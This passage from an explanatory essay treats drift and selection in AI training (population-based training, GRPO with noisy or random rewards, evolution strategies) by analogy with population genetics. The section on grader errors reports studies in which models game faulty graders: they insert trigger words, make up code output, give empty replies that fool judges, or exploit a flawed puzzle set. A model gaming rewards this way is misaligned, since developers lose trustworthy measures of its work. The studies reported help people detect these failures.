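The algorithm learns more slowly as a result. For a OneMax string of 100 bits, a typical record would need about 1,250 comparisons between strings that differ at a position before the advantage of a 1 there reached four standard deviations. The threshold has to be this strict because the algorithm tests many positions many times. Zheng and Doerr call early results with drift-resistant algorithms promising, but note that researchers have tried them on only a few test functions and have also found a negative result.

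Zheng and Doerr prefer to stop each run before drift has had time to act. Their procedure starts the cGA with K = 2, stops it after a number of steps proportional to K², and restarts it with K doubled and every frequency reset to one half. Each run takes four times as many steps as the previous one, so all the earlier runs together take only about a third as many as the last. The version that did best overall in their experiments scores K²/ln n strings per run, at two strings per step. For K = 100 and n = 100, this is about 1,090 steps, whereas a neutral bit takes 6,900 on average to settle.

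The developer does not have to know in advance how noisy the scores are, as they otherwise would to choose the right K. This is an advantage because, for noisy versions of OneMax, the values of K based on existing theory were roughly 1,000 times larger than necessary.

Zheng and Doerr chose restarts over adjusting K during a run because it is difficult to tell whether a given update reflects the score or luck, and because it is unclear how to repair the frequencies once drift has distorted them. A developer who finds an odd habit in a half-trained model faces the same problems. Larger batches from then on will slow further drift, but they will not remove a neutral habit that the model has already acquired. If the developer restarts from the original model with larger batches, the habit may stay rare.

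### Population-based training

The algorithms above draw each position independently, so an accidental association between two positions lasts for only one batch. Population-based training copies whole models, so an association can last as long as the line of copies. In the game-playing experiments of Jaderberg and colleagues, the models start with randomly drawn settings and train for between 1 and 10 million steps of play before each round of copying. Under one rule, the algorithm replaces models in the bottom fifth with copies of models in the top fifth. Under a stricter rule, it compares each model's last ten episodes with those of one random rival, and copies the rival only if the rival's average is higher and the difference passes a t-test. The algorithm then alters or redraws the copied settings, and training resumes.

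Copying helped large populations more than small ones. Ten models trained independently on the Atari game Amidar reached an average best score of 1,742, and copying lowered it to 1,511. With 80 models, copying raised the score from 2,055 to 3,018. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute small populations' poor results to a lack of diversity, which lets the search get stuck.

In the two experiments whose family trees they drew, all the final models descended from a single initial model. This would eventually happen even if the scores were meaningless, because the number of surviving lines can never rise, so it doesn't show that the ancestor was the best. With 40 models and the bottom-fifth rule, luck alone would leave one surviving line after roughly 130 rounds of copying. Every model would then have any peculiarity that the ancestor had from the start and that later training did not change.

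### A noisy tournament

The breeder's equation gives the improvement in the models from a round of copying. Suppose their true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, and each evaluation adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The variances are 1 and 4, so true quality accounts for a fifth of the variance in scores, and h² = 0.2. The scores have a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24 points. In a large population, the top fifth of a normal distribution averages 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the winners score about 3.1 points above average. Their true quality is only about 0.2 × 3.1 = 0.6 points above average, and their average lead would fall to about that if the developer tested them again.

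Averaging several independent evaluations of each model reduces the noise:

| Evaluations per model | h² | Apparent lead of the top fifth | Real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| Unlimited | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The first few repeat tests of each model help most. If a developer can run 100 evaluations and wants only the best model, testing 25 models four times each gives an expected real lead of about 1.4 points, compared with 1.1 for testing 100 models once each. The advantage is even larger after accounting for the compute needed to train the 75 extra models.

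Repetition helps less if each evaluation uses the same questions, because a model that happens to do well on them will do so every time. If this effect accounts for half of the noise variance, no amount of repetition can raise h² above one third or the real lead of the top fifth above about 0.8 points.

A significance test mainly reduces the number of copies. Suppose the 2 points of noise remain after averaging ten episodes. A rival would then have to score about 6 points higher to pass a t-test at the usual 5 per cent level. This would happen in about 3 per cent of comparisons, and in 2.5 per cent even if all the models were equally good. The rivals that pass are truly better by about 1.4 points on average, hardly more than the 1.25 points that separate the top fifth from the bottom fifth. With noise this large, extra evaluation would help more than a stricter test.

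### What happens to an unmeasured trait

More evaluation does not protect a trait that the score ignores. Suppose that ten of 20 chatbots habitually open with "What a lovely question", and that this habit is unrelated to their scores. The developer keeps the best four and makes five copies of each. The four winners are a random draw with respect to the habit, so there is about a 9 per cent chance that all of them have it or none does, which would make the habit universal or eliminate it in a single round. If the developer repeats the procedure and the copies do not change their habits in between, the chance that the habit has become universal or disappeared is 54 per cent after four rounds and 89 per cent after ten.

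Measuring quality perfectly would change which chatbots win, but the number of winners would still be four. It could even speed up the loss of variety, because copies of the best chatbot would tend to win again in the next round and spread whatever habits they have. This is the genetic draft that Neher describes in populations without recombination.

Copying less aggressively slows drift. If only the bottom four of the 20 chatbots copy the top four, the effective population size rises from about 5 to about 35, so neutral habits drift roughly seven times more slowly. In the noisy tournament, the average real improvement per round falls from about 0.6 to 0.25 points. The developer gives up some speed for a much larger reduction in drift, as in Robertson's comparison of breeding from ten birds or fifty. If the habit matters, the developer can also measure it directly and choose winners that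 differ in it.

### Greedy copying

Even an accurate score can favour the wrong models if it is measured too early. In *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Lowering the learning rate raises accuracy immediately, so population-based training (PBT) copied the models that lowered it early. Those models then learned too slowly to catch up with models whose rate stayed high for longer. PBT's schedules reached 71.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 76.6 per cent for a hand-tuned one. This is misdirected selection, because it reliably favours quick gains over the final accuracy the developer wants.

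Dalibard and Jaderberg's remedy, FIRE PBT, divides the models into groups. One group competes on current accuracy, while the others compete on how fast their models improve when trained with the next group's settings. Weights pass from one group to the next only when the incoming model is ahead at significantly more points on the learning curve (p < 0.01). If the curves have ten points in common, it must be ahead at all ten. This test is less strict than it looks, because neighbouring points on a learning curve are not independent. The schedules found this way reached 76.5 per cent accuracy.

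Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, found that copying can also hurt performance in longer training. They trained 32 agents on each of five simulated movement tasks. After 50 million steps, PBT performed about as well as random search, which trains models with different settings and never copies. After a billion steps, PBT had fallen behind on four of the five tasks. On Walker2D, where a two-legged figure learns to walk, PBT scored 3,870 and random search 7,005.

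Noisy evaluation is an unlikely explanation, because Doulazmi and colleagues averaged each score over 512 episodes. Poor choices of settings were only part of the problem. In a further experiment, the team gave every agent the same fixed settings, so copying could spread only weights. PBT still did worse than independent training on some tasks, which the team attributes to a loss of diversity. On other tasks copying improved the results, which shows that PBT can gain from spreading lucky discoveries without tuning anything.

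The paper's method divides the population into four groups that copy every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps, respectively. If an agent from a slower group does better than one from a faster group, the faster group can adopt its weights and settings. Slower groups can adopt only weights from faster ones, so that short-sighted settings do not spread to them. After a billion steps, this method did better than PBT and random search on all five tasks and scored 9,545 on Walker2D.

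### Population-based training of language models

In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) applied PBT to language models that learn from automatically checked answers. In the main puzzle experiment, they scored each model on 229 validation puzzles with two answers per puzzle, which gives a standard error of up to 2 percentage points at 75 per cent accuracy. Eight independently trained models averaged 75.4 per cent on the test, where the models with the best and worst validation scores differed by only 5 points. A single validation score is therefore a rather noisy guide to which model is better.

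Xu and colleagues respond by setting stricter conditions for copying weights. Only models in the bottom quarter can change. A model in this group that trails the leader by a moderate margin keeps its weights and gets altered settings. It copies another model's weights only if it trails by more. The possible sources include earlier versions of models that scored at least as well as the current leader, which also preserves some variety.

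With well-tuned initial settings, this raised the average test accuracy on the puzzles from 75.4 to 77.6 per cent. The model that did best in validation improved only from 78.0 to 78.1 per cent. Copying therefore mostly brought the weaker models up to the level of the best independent run. The benefit was much larger with poor initial settings. Independent training ended at an average of 41 per cent, copying alone at 70, and copying with altered settings at 76.

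Copying also made the models perform more alike. With copying alone and good initial settings, the models that did best and worst in validation differed by 0.2 points on the test, compared with 5 points for independent training. This agreement is weak evidence that another population would reach the same result, because models that copy one another are not independent replicates. The evidence that the method improves performance is stronger, since it also raised average results on three other benchmarks. Xu and colleagues report only accuracy and task completion, so their results do not show whether the copied models also came to share unscored traits.

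They also found an error in the original puzzle set that repeating the evaluation would not have exposed. About half the boards for one sliding-tile puzzle were impossible to solve, so a model that always answered "no solution" would have earned about half the available score. Training on the uncorrected puzzles could have spread that habit by misdirected selection.

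## Experiments with corrupted and random rewards

Researchers test how much a grader's mistakes matter by adding known mistakes to an accurate grader and comparing the results with training on the accurate one. Most use maths or programming tasks, where a program can check the answers. In the extreme case, a coin toss decides the reward. This shows what the rest of the training procedure does without selection, as unselected control lines do in breeding experiments.

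### Rewards flipped at random

In *Rate or Fate?*, Ali Rad and colleagues tested their prediction that training changes direction when J crosses zero. They used GRPO to train Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, to write Python programs, and flipped the verdicts on its programs at various rates. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted.

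However, the noisy runs did not catch up with the clean ones in two passes through the training data. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, gives the scores at J = 0.3. The model reached 20.8 per cent with accurate rewards, 16.0 per cent when most errors were false negatives, and 14.6 per cent when most were false positives.

According to the theory, training at a given J is faster when the rewards vary less, which partly explains why false positives do more harm than false negatives. Suppose the model fails four times in five. A grader that fails 60 per cent of correct programs and passes 10 per cent of faulty ones gives a reward 16 per cent of the time. If the two error rates are swapped, it gives one 66 per cent of the time. The rewards from the first grader vary less, so training runs about 30 per cent faster. In groups of eight the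 difference shrinks to about 14 per cent, because when rewards are scarce, more groups have no rewarded rollouts and the model learns nothing from them.

Some models tolerate far more noise than this. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for some questions, so that every wrong answer to those questions earned a reward and every right answer earned none. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.82 to 72.02 per cent on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, when 40 per cent of the training questions were flipped. It reached 75.85 per cent with accurate rewards. When half the questions were flipped, which makes J zero, the model did not learn.

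A one-prompt theory would predict that the model learns wrong answers to the flipped questions. Learning them probably did little harm on new questions because the model uses the same weights for all questions. Sound reasoning earned a reward on 60 per cent of the questions, so selection consistently favoured it as a broad disposition. The wrong answers rewarded on the rest had little in common, so each was only a narrow habit.

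J alone does not predict the result, though. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for only 30 per cent of the questions. J was then 0.4, twice its value in Qwen's successful run, and the theory predicts slower learning at worst. Some property of the starting model must also matter, unless the Llama run was unlucky.

The effect of reward errors also depends on whether they fall on whole groups or single rollouts. In experiments by Plesner and colleagues that the survey describes, flipping the rewards in up to 15 per cent of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, but flipping 10 per cent of individual rollouts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain the difference. If all eight rollouts in a group are correct, flipping the whole group leaves eight equal rewards,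 so every advantage stays at zero. Flipping one of the eight gives that correct rollout an advantage of −2.65, and the model learns to avoid it. All-correct groups are common when a model has nearly mastered its task.

Losses from random flips have also varied with the training setup. According to the survey, El Mansouri and colleagues trained models for a fixed time with a KL penalty and no clipping, and found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the score under noisy rewards by about 6 points. Longer training would not necessarily recover the rest of the loss, because a KL penalty keeps the bad answers from vanishing.

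### Errors a model can learn to trigger

Random flips cannot teach a model to cheat, because no kind of reply attracts them more than another. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared them with errors that depend on what the model writes. They trained two models on sums with several decimal numbers, using 64 new questions and 256 rollouts per step for 500 steps. In some runs the grader passed every reply that contained a particular word, whether or not the answer was right. In others it passed answers within 10 per cent of the right one, or failed right answers in a common mathematical format. Afterwards the team tested the models on 500 fresh questions:

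| Grader | Qwen3-1.7B accuracy | OLMo3-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Accurate | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10 per cent | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
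| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The models learned to avoid the format that the grader disliked, which did them little harm. Both word triggers spread, but different habits spread with them. With "Certainly", the models mostly kept their usual working and put the word in front. With "python", they wrote imitation code and then made up its output because they couldn't run it. Selection for "python" therefore also spread a bad way of doing arithmetic.

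Egashira and colleagues measured this association with what they call conditional advantage. They calculated the GRPO advantage that each reply would have had with an accurate grader, and averaged it over the replies that contained the trigger. The result is positive if those replies are better than average and negative if they are worse. The team then trained OLMo3-7B 51 more times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs show the pattern:

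| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |

The conditional advantage times the initial frequency is a poor guide to the size of the damage, although Gupta and Joshi summarise these results by saying that the damage follows this product. The product is only about twice as large for "reason step by" as for "let me verify", yet the first phrase destroyed the model's accuracy and the second did almost no harm. Egashira and colleagues themselves treat the two quantities as separate factors.

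The difference between these two phrases makes sense because a trigger must become common before correct answers do. A reply with the trigger always earns a reward of 1, while any other reply earns 1 only if it is correct. When the model is right a fifth of the time, the trigger raises the expected reward by about 0.8. This gain shrinks as the model improves and would be zero if the model were always right. GRPO is also slow to spread a rare variant. By the law for GRPO in the theory section, a trigger at 12.8 per cent initially spreads about four times as fast as one at 5.9 per cent.

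A rare gene may also fail to spread, but usually because accidents eliminate its few carriers. Here, a trigger at 5.9 per cent appears about 15 times in the first 256 rollouts, so chance is unlikely to eliminate it. It fails because a better competitor spreads. The main results also came out the same way in three seeds, as expected if selection determined them. "Add the first" was just as rare but spread because correct answers tended to contain it. Once nearly every reply contained the phrase, nearly all earned the reward, so the reward could do little to improve the model further.

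The team also tried unreliable triggers. When "python" earned the undeserved pass only half the time, training was almost as good as with an accurate grader. The survey attributes this to a conditional advantage that was too low, but that advantage depends on the accurate grader's verdicts and does not change with the trigger's reliability. A better explanation is that selection first favours the trigger and then turns against it. A wrong reply with the trigger now earns 0.5 on average, which is more than ordinary replies earn until the model gets half the sums right, and less after that. At 80 per cent reliability, the reversal should happen later. Qwen's accuracy did begin to collapse in that run, then recovered after about 100 steps. At 100 per cent reliability, the reversal never happens, because a correct answer can earn no more than the trigger does.

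A grader's average error rate can therefore be misleading. Egashira and colleagues found that accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer did more harm than accepting them on both sides, even though the one-sided grader made fewer mistakes at the start. The effect of a faulty rule also depends on the starting model. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during the experiment, so the faulty rule had no effect on it.

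Occasional use of an accurate grader improves accuracy more than it reduces the habit of producing the trigger. Using one every tenth step restored most of the lost progress in the milder cases, and using one every second step prevented the "python" collapse. In most of these runs, the model kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working, because the accurate grader did not penalise the word itself.

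### Errors in real graders

Egashira and colleagues designed their errors to be easy to study. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) instead examines errors in a test suite already in use, and argues that random flips fail to represent persistent errors on particular tasks. Such errors are not always exploitable. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of leaky tests for short Python problems, where faulty passes raised the training reward by about 8 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems. The wrong programs that passed did not become more common over 800 steps.

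Language models used as judges have been easier to fool. The survey reports that one judge accepted replies containing only an opener, such as "Thought Process:", and that such replies came to make up 94 per cent of the output of a model trained against it. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, a judge that gave only a pass or a fail sometimes passed empty replies. Training on maths problems collapsed in 5 of 10 seeds, mostly because the model settled on empty replies within about 170 steps.

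A neutral variant takes over only as often as its starting frequency, so drift would rarely produce an even split between seeds if the variant started out rare. If 1 per cent of replies were empty at the start and the judge scored them no differently from other replies, the chance of their taking over at least five runs in ten would be about 1 in 40 million. Selection must have favoured them. Luck probably decided which runs produced enough empty replies early on for selection to act on, as it does with a rare useful mutation. This case is closer to Kimura's single copy than the decimal sums are, because the triggers in those sums were common enough to turn up under every seed.

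Li and colleagues also retrained the judge on the replies that had fooled it. This prevented all eight collapses they had seen on two datasets, which is good evidence that the judge's mistakes caused them. A fresh search still found replies that the retrained judges wrongly passed between 9 and 31 per cent of the time. The exact risk of collapse is also uncertain, since an observed rate of 5 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 19 to 81 per cent.

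### Rewards from coin tosses

With random rewards, any change should be drift unless the algorithm has a bias. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, and gave each rollout a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points. It rose by 29.1 points with accurate rewards, and by 24.1 points with rewards only for answers that matched a chosen wrong answer.

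These gains did not appear in other model families. Random rewards either lowered the accuracy of Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo2 models or left it roughly unchanged. Smaller models also tended to benefit less. Shao and colleagues therefore advise testing any new reward on several model families, since many published methods had been shown to work only on Qwen.

Part of the gain came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B writing Python code more often in its solutions. Before training, it already did so in 65 per cent of them, although it could not run the code. Solutions with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for those without. Random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6 per cent. If both success rates had stayed the same, this increase would have added about 10 percentage points to accuracy. Across the different rewards, problems on which the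 model switched to code accounted for 58 per cent of the total improvement on average.

The team also rewarded Qwen2.5-Math directly for using the word "python". Within 20 steps the model was writing code in more than 99 per cent of its solutions, and its accuracy improved. Much the same reward ruined a different Qwen model in the experiment with decimal sums. Qwen2.5-Math had apparently learned to work through code accurately during its earlier training, whereas the other model made up the results. A developer cannot tell from the reward alone whether the behaviour that accompanies a rewarded habit will be useful.

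Accurate rewards also increased the use of code at first, but code became less common as the model got better at solving problems in words. Random rewards produced no such decline. This fits a process that strengthens existing habits whether or not they help. The increase under random rewards was too steady to look like drift, which suggests that something other than the reward pushed the model in a consistent direction.

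### How clipping favours likely outputs

In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the push to clipping. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of rollouts, because generating text is slow. After the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that generated the rollouts, and clipping limits how far it can move from that earlier model. The algorithm compares the new probability of each token (a word or part of a word) with the old one. With the usual limits, it stops making a token from an above-average rollout more likely once the token's probability has risen by 20 per cent, and stops making a token from a below-average rollout less likely once its probability has fallen by 20 per cent.

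Suppose a token has a probability of 5 per cent, and random rewards would double its probability after half of the batches and halve it after the other half. Without clipping, a rise and a fall cancel out, because 2 × 0.5 = 1. If clipping limits each change to 20 per cent, a rise and a fall together multiply the probability by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so after ten of each the token has lost a third of its probability. A token that starts at 90 per cent cannot rise by 20 per cent, so the upper limit never restrains it, and it gains what the rarer tokens lose. Likely tokens therefore become more likely even though the average reward is the same for every token.

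Real updates are much smaller than this, and clipping doesn't affect those that stay within the limits. Updates to other tokens can also push a token past a limit. The example shows the direction of the effect but greatly exaggerates its speed.

The two limits work against each other. A rise and a fall would multiply the rare token's probability by 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 with only the upper limit, and by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 with only the lower limit. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) derive the same pattern for simplified versions of GRPO in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. Under random rewards, the upper limit makes the model's output less varied and the lower limit makes it more varied. This result depends on a few tokens having most of the probability, as is typical in trained language models, so it may not hold for a newly initialised network. Park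 and colleagues also find that, with ordinary settings, random rewards reduce variety in a broad range of model families.

Shao and colleagues removed clipping in two ways. They switched it off in the training code, and in other runs they made only one update per batch, so the model had not yet changed when the update was calculated and no token could have reached a limit. Over 650 steps, the increase in code and accuracy that they had seen with clipping did not reappear. Further unclipped runs with different seeds sometimes improved and sometimes got worse, as expected under drift.

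Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with the same model and similar settings but got the opposite result. Accuracy often improved in their unclipped runs and fell in some clipped ones. Clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens, and they calculate that its contribution to the training signal was at least 17 times smaller than that of the unclipped part. They agree that clipping made the output less varied but deny that this explains the gains.

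The comparison of sizes is weaker evidence than it appears. Under random rewards the unclipped part averages out to zero, so its total effect grows only with the square root of the number of updates, whereas a consistent bias grows in proportion to that number. A bias 17 times smaller than the noise would catch up after about 300 (17²) updates, and Shao and colleagues trained for 300 steps in their main experiment. The factor of 17 is only a lower bound, so catching up could take much longer, but a small bias could still matter. The unclipped runs that improved are a better argument against clipping as the cause of the accuracy gains, though they do not show that accuracy would rise on average, since a few lucky seeds could produce the same result.

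### Contamination and model strength

The model may also have seen the test problems during training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6 per cent of the problems, and Llama3.1-8B for 3.8 per cent. Neither model could complete any problems from a newer set. This strongly suggests that the MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data, in which case random rewards may have helped it recall answers.

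To test this, Wu and colleagues trained the same model on newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have memorised. The model improved steadily with accurate rewards, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. They conclude that the gains on MATH-500 came from memory. However, the new problems are also of a different type from those in MATH-500, and habits that help with competition problems might not help with long calculations.

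*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies particular layers in the network that it says switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. Its tests treat a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This partly assumes the conclusion, since a model whose reasoning had improved would also get some questions right that it had previously got wrong.

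Some of the gain may reflect a starting score that was measured too low. The untrained model scored 49.4 per cent in the experiment by Shao and colleagues, but *Spurious Rewards*, a summary by the chip company Graphcore's research group, notes that others put the figure at 64.3 per cent. Measured from there, the gain from random rewards would be about 6.5 points instead of 21.4, and the gain from accurate ones about 14. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue more generally that anyone claiming improved reasoning should at least show that the trained model beats what the original can do with a standard prompt. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse when their questions came in the official chat format, so much of the apparent learning may have been the model getting used to the format.

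Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit from random rewards because most of their answers are right, so few wrong answers are rewarded by chance. In their experiments, a strong distilled version of Llama improved under random rewards, while a smaller Qwen-Math model did not make similar gains. The Llama result shows that the effect is not unique to Qwen. But Chen and colleagues say the models behind it had been exposed to MATH-500, so it does not rule out contamination as the cause.

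Chen and colleagues' analysis explains the steadiness of strong models under random rewards better than their improvement. Take a group of 16 answers, n of them correct. With an accurate grader, the correct answers together score n(16 − n)/16 above the group's average. In Chen and colleagues' calculation, the average loss of this signal under random rewards is the same size, so on average nothing is left to favour correct answers, however strong the model is. The variance of the loss is n(16 − n)/64, which is largest when half the answers are right and small when nearly all of them are. Accuracy should therefore fluctuate less in a strong model, but this alone would not make it rise.

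### The same rewards for two models

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the model from the effect of its rollouts. They took two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one saved at the end of its main training and one saved slightly later, after training on a more selective mixture of texts had begun. Each version wrote a set of answers to newly generated arithmetic problems, and the team assigned random rewards to the answers. Both versions then trained on both sets, with the same reward for each answer, in 16 paired runs of 500 updates per set.

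| Who wrote the answers | Who trained on them | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from both sets of answers. Wrong answers that happened to earn a reward cannot explain the difference, because both versions had the same number of them, and neither can memorisation, because the problems were new. Mao and colleagues conclude that random training can bring out abilities that a model has but rarely uses, and that the later version had more of them.

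The design is stronger than the averages, one of which depends largely on a single run. With the earlier version's answers, the average gain was 4.5 points, but 4.2 of those came from one run in which the later version rose from 13.5 to 80 per cent. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average. With the later version's answers, the average gain is still nearly 12 points when the best run is left out.

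In further experiments with random rewards, where the model trained on its own new answers, the results varied just as widely. Four of eight runs from the later version ended at between 59 and 77.5 per cent, and these accounted for most of that version's average gain of 26.8 points. Across the 12 versions tested from this later stage of training, the average gain ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three versions gained more than 10 points.

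Accuracy that starts low can also rise on average even if training does not favour correct answers. A model at 13.5 per cent can lose at most 13.5 points but gain up to 86.5. If its habits change at random, a few runs may result in a much better way of answering, and their large gains can outweigh the small losses in other runs. This would fit the mixture of large gains and small changes, although Mao and colleagues did not measure the underlying habits closely enough to confirm it.

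The wording of the task also mattered. The team replaced the arithmetic questions with meaningless strings of tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. A model that started at 20.5 per cent accuracy on real problems reached as much as 68.5 per cent after this training. When the team also removed the instruction, accuracy stayed at or below 23 per cent in all 32 runs. The instruction evidently brought out the habits that the random updates acted on. It contained no answers, so the model must already have had most of the ability it needed.

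### Telling drift from algorithmic bias

A developer who uses random rewards as a control should therefore expect bias as well as drift. If "What a lovely question" was already the polite chatbot's most common opening and becomes more common in every run with shuffled scores, clipping is a plausible cause, which the developer can test by repeating the runs with one update per batch. If the phrase then rises in some runs and falls in others, clipping caused the consistent rise, and the remaining spread is an estimate of drift.

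Random rewards can change how varied a model's choices are even without clipping. Chen and colleagues analysed a model that chooses between two options. Unclipped random updates make its choices less varied on average if the more likely option has a probability below about 82 per cent, and more varied if the probability is above that. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, variety increased when they disabled clipping. The effect depends on the square of the learning rate, so smaller steps weaken it, but a developer still cannot attribute every change in variety to either clipping or drift.

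Most of these studies measured only accuracy, so they do not show whether random rewards also change a model's dispositions. Some also counted habits such as writing code, opening with "Certainly" or giving no answer, but only ones that affected the score or the answers. A model's politeness could change a good deal during such a run without affecting its accuracy on maths problems. The range of models is also narrow. Of the 46 studies Gupta and Joshi count that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics. To estimate drift in politeness, a developer would have to measure politeness directly, across several seeds and preferably in more than one family of models.

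## Measurements of random wandering in evolution strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) allow a more direct measurement of drift than experiments with random rewards, which reveal it only through its effect on a model's behaviour. Researchers can calculate from theory how far chance alone should move a model's weights, then compare that with the measured distance between the original and trained weights.

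### Why weights that do not affect the reward still move

After scoring its N noisy copies of the model, ES changes each weight w of the original as follows:

w ← w + (α/N) × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N).

Here α is the step size, and εᵢ is the noise added to this weight in copy i, divided by the noise's standard deviation. Zᵢ is copy i's score, rescaled so that the N scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

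If the weight has no effect on the reward, its noise is unrelated to the scores and the sum in brackets averages zero. The squares of the rescaled scores always add up to N, which gives the sum a variance of N and the step a variance of α²/N. Successive steps are independent, so after T steps the variance is α²T/N. For a model with d such weights, the expected squared distance from the starting point is therefore

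α²Td/N.

As in GRPO, rescaling the scores keeps the steps the same size even when the scores are pure noise.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) derived this formula in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* and tested it on a model with 4.02 billion weights. With N = 30, α = 0.00075 and T = 100, a typical weight should move by about 0.0014. The expected squared distance for the whole model is about 7,540, which gives a distance of 86.8, close to the 87.3 they measured.

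Learning contributes almost nothing to this distance. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) analyses an idealised case in which the reward rises steadily in one direction and the scores contain no other noise. Each step then moves the model by α in the rewarded direction on average, and by about α√(d/N) in all the other directions combined. For the model above, the second movement is about 11,600 times as long as the first.

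ES can still learn because movements in the rewarded direction add up, while random movements partly cancel. If the rewarded direction stays the same for 100 steps, the model moves 100α, or 0.075, along it. Chance typically moves the model only 0.0014 along any other single direction, so the rewarded movement is about 55 times as large (the square root of NT). The total distance moved is large only because the random movement is spread over four billion directions.

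Random movement can also do harm. Dailey and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model on small Sudoku puzzles and added noise to it at various stages. The noise hardly changed the model's average score before training, but consistently lowered it after 100 steps. For much of the run, all 30 noisy copies scored worse than the model they came from. The model kept improving anyway, because the copies' relative scores still showed which directions were better, and each step was only about an eleventh as long as the noise.

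At the usual ratio of step size to noise, the random-walk formula implies that the accumulated wandering becomes as large as the noise in one copy after 4N steps, where N is the number of copies. With 30 copies, this takes 120 steps. Selection can correct the resulting damage to the rewarded task, but not to an ability that has no effect on the reward.

### ES and GRPO on four tasks

Hoy and colleagues compared ES with GRPO on the number puzzle Countdown, maths problems, chemistry questions and yes-or-no reading questions, using 200 training prompts for each. When they trained a fresh model on each task, 100 steps of ES gave slightly better accuracy than GRPO on three tasks but trailed by 6.8 percentage points on chemistry. After 300 steps, ES was ahead on all four. The two methods reached similar accuracy, but the 100-step ES runs took about 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO, and the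 300-step runs about 11 times as much.

They also trained one model on the four tasks in turn, with 100 steps of ES for each. The distances from the original model follow the prediction closely:

| Latest task | ES, predicted | ES, measured | GRPO, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 86.8 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| Maths | 122.8 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| Chemistry | 150.4 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| Reading | 173.7 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

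ES moved the model 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did. Changing the task made no visible difference to the ES distance, as expected if almost none of the movement depends on the task. In longer runs of 500 steps, the squared distance grew in proportion to the number of steps, at a rate within 4 per cent of the prediction for both a Qwen and a Llama model. The exceptions were the few weights in the normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network; many of these weights moved quickly at first and then levelled off.

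The two methods also moved the model in almost unrelated directions. The cosine of the angle between their updates, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for a right angle, was between 0.0001 and 0.0003 for Qwen. Two random directions in a space this large would typically have a cosine of about 0.000016, so the updates had more in common than chance would produce, but still very little. Hoy and colleagues tested models along the straight line between the two solutions and found no sharp drop in accuracy. Most of the difference between the solutions therefore has little effect on the trained tasks.

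Hoy and colleagues infer from the match with the formula that nearly all directions are flat, meaning that moving along them doesn't change the reward. The match is also compatible with many directions affecting the reward slightly, because such small effects would hardly show within 500 steps. These directions would resemble Ohta's nearly neutral mutations.

### Effects on tasks outside training

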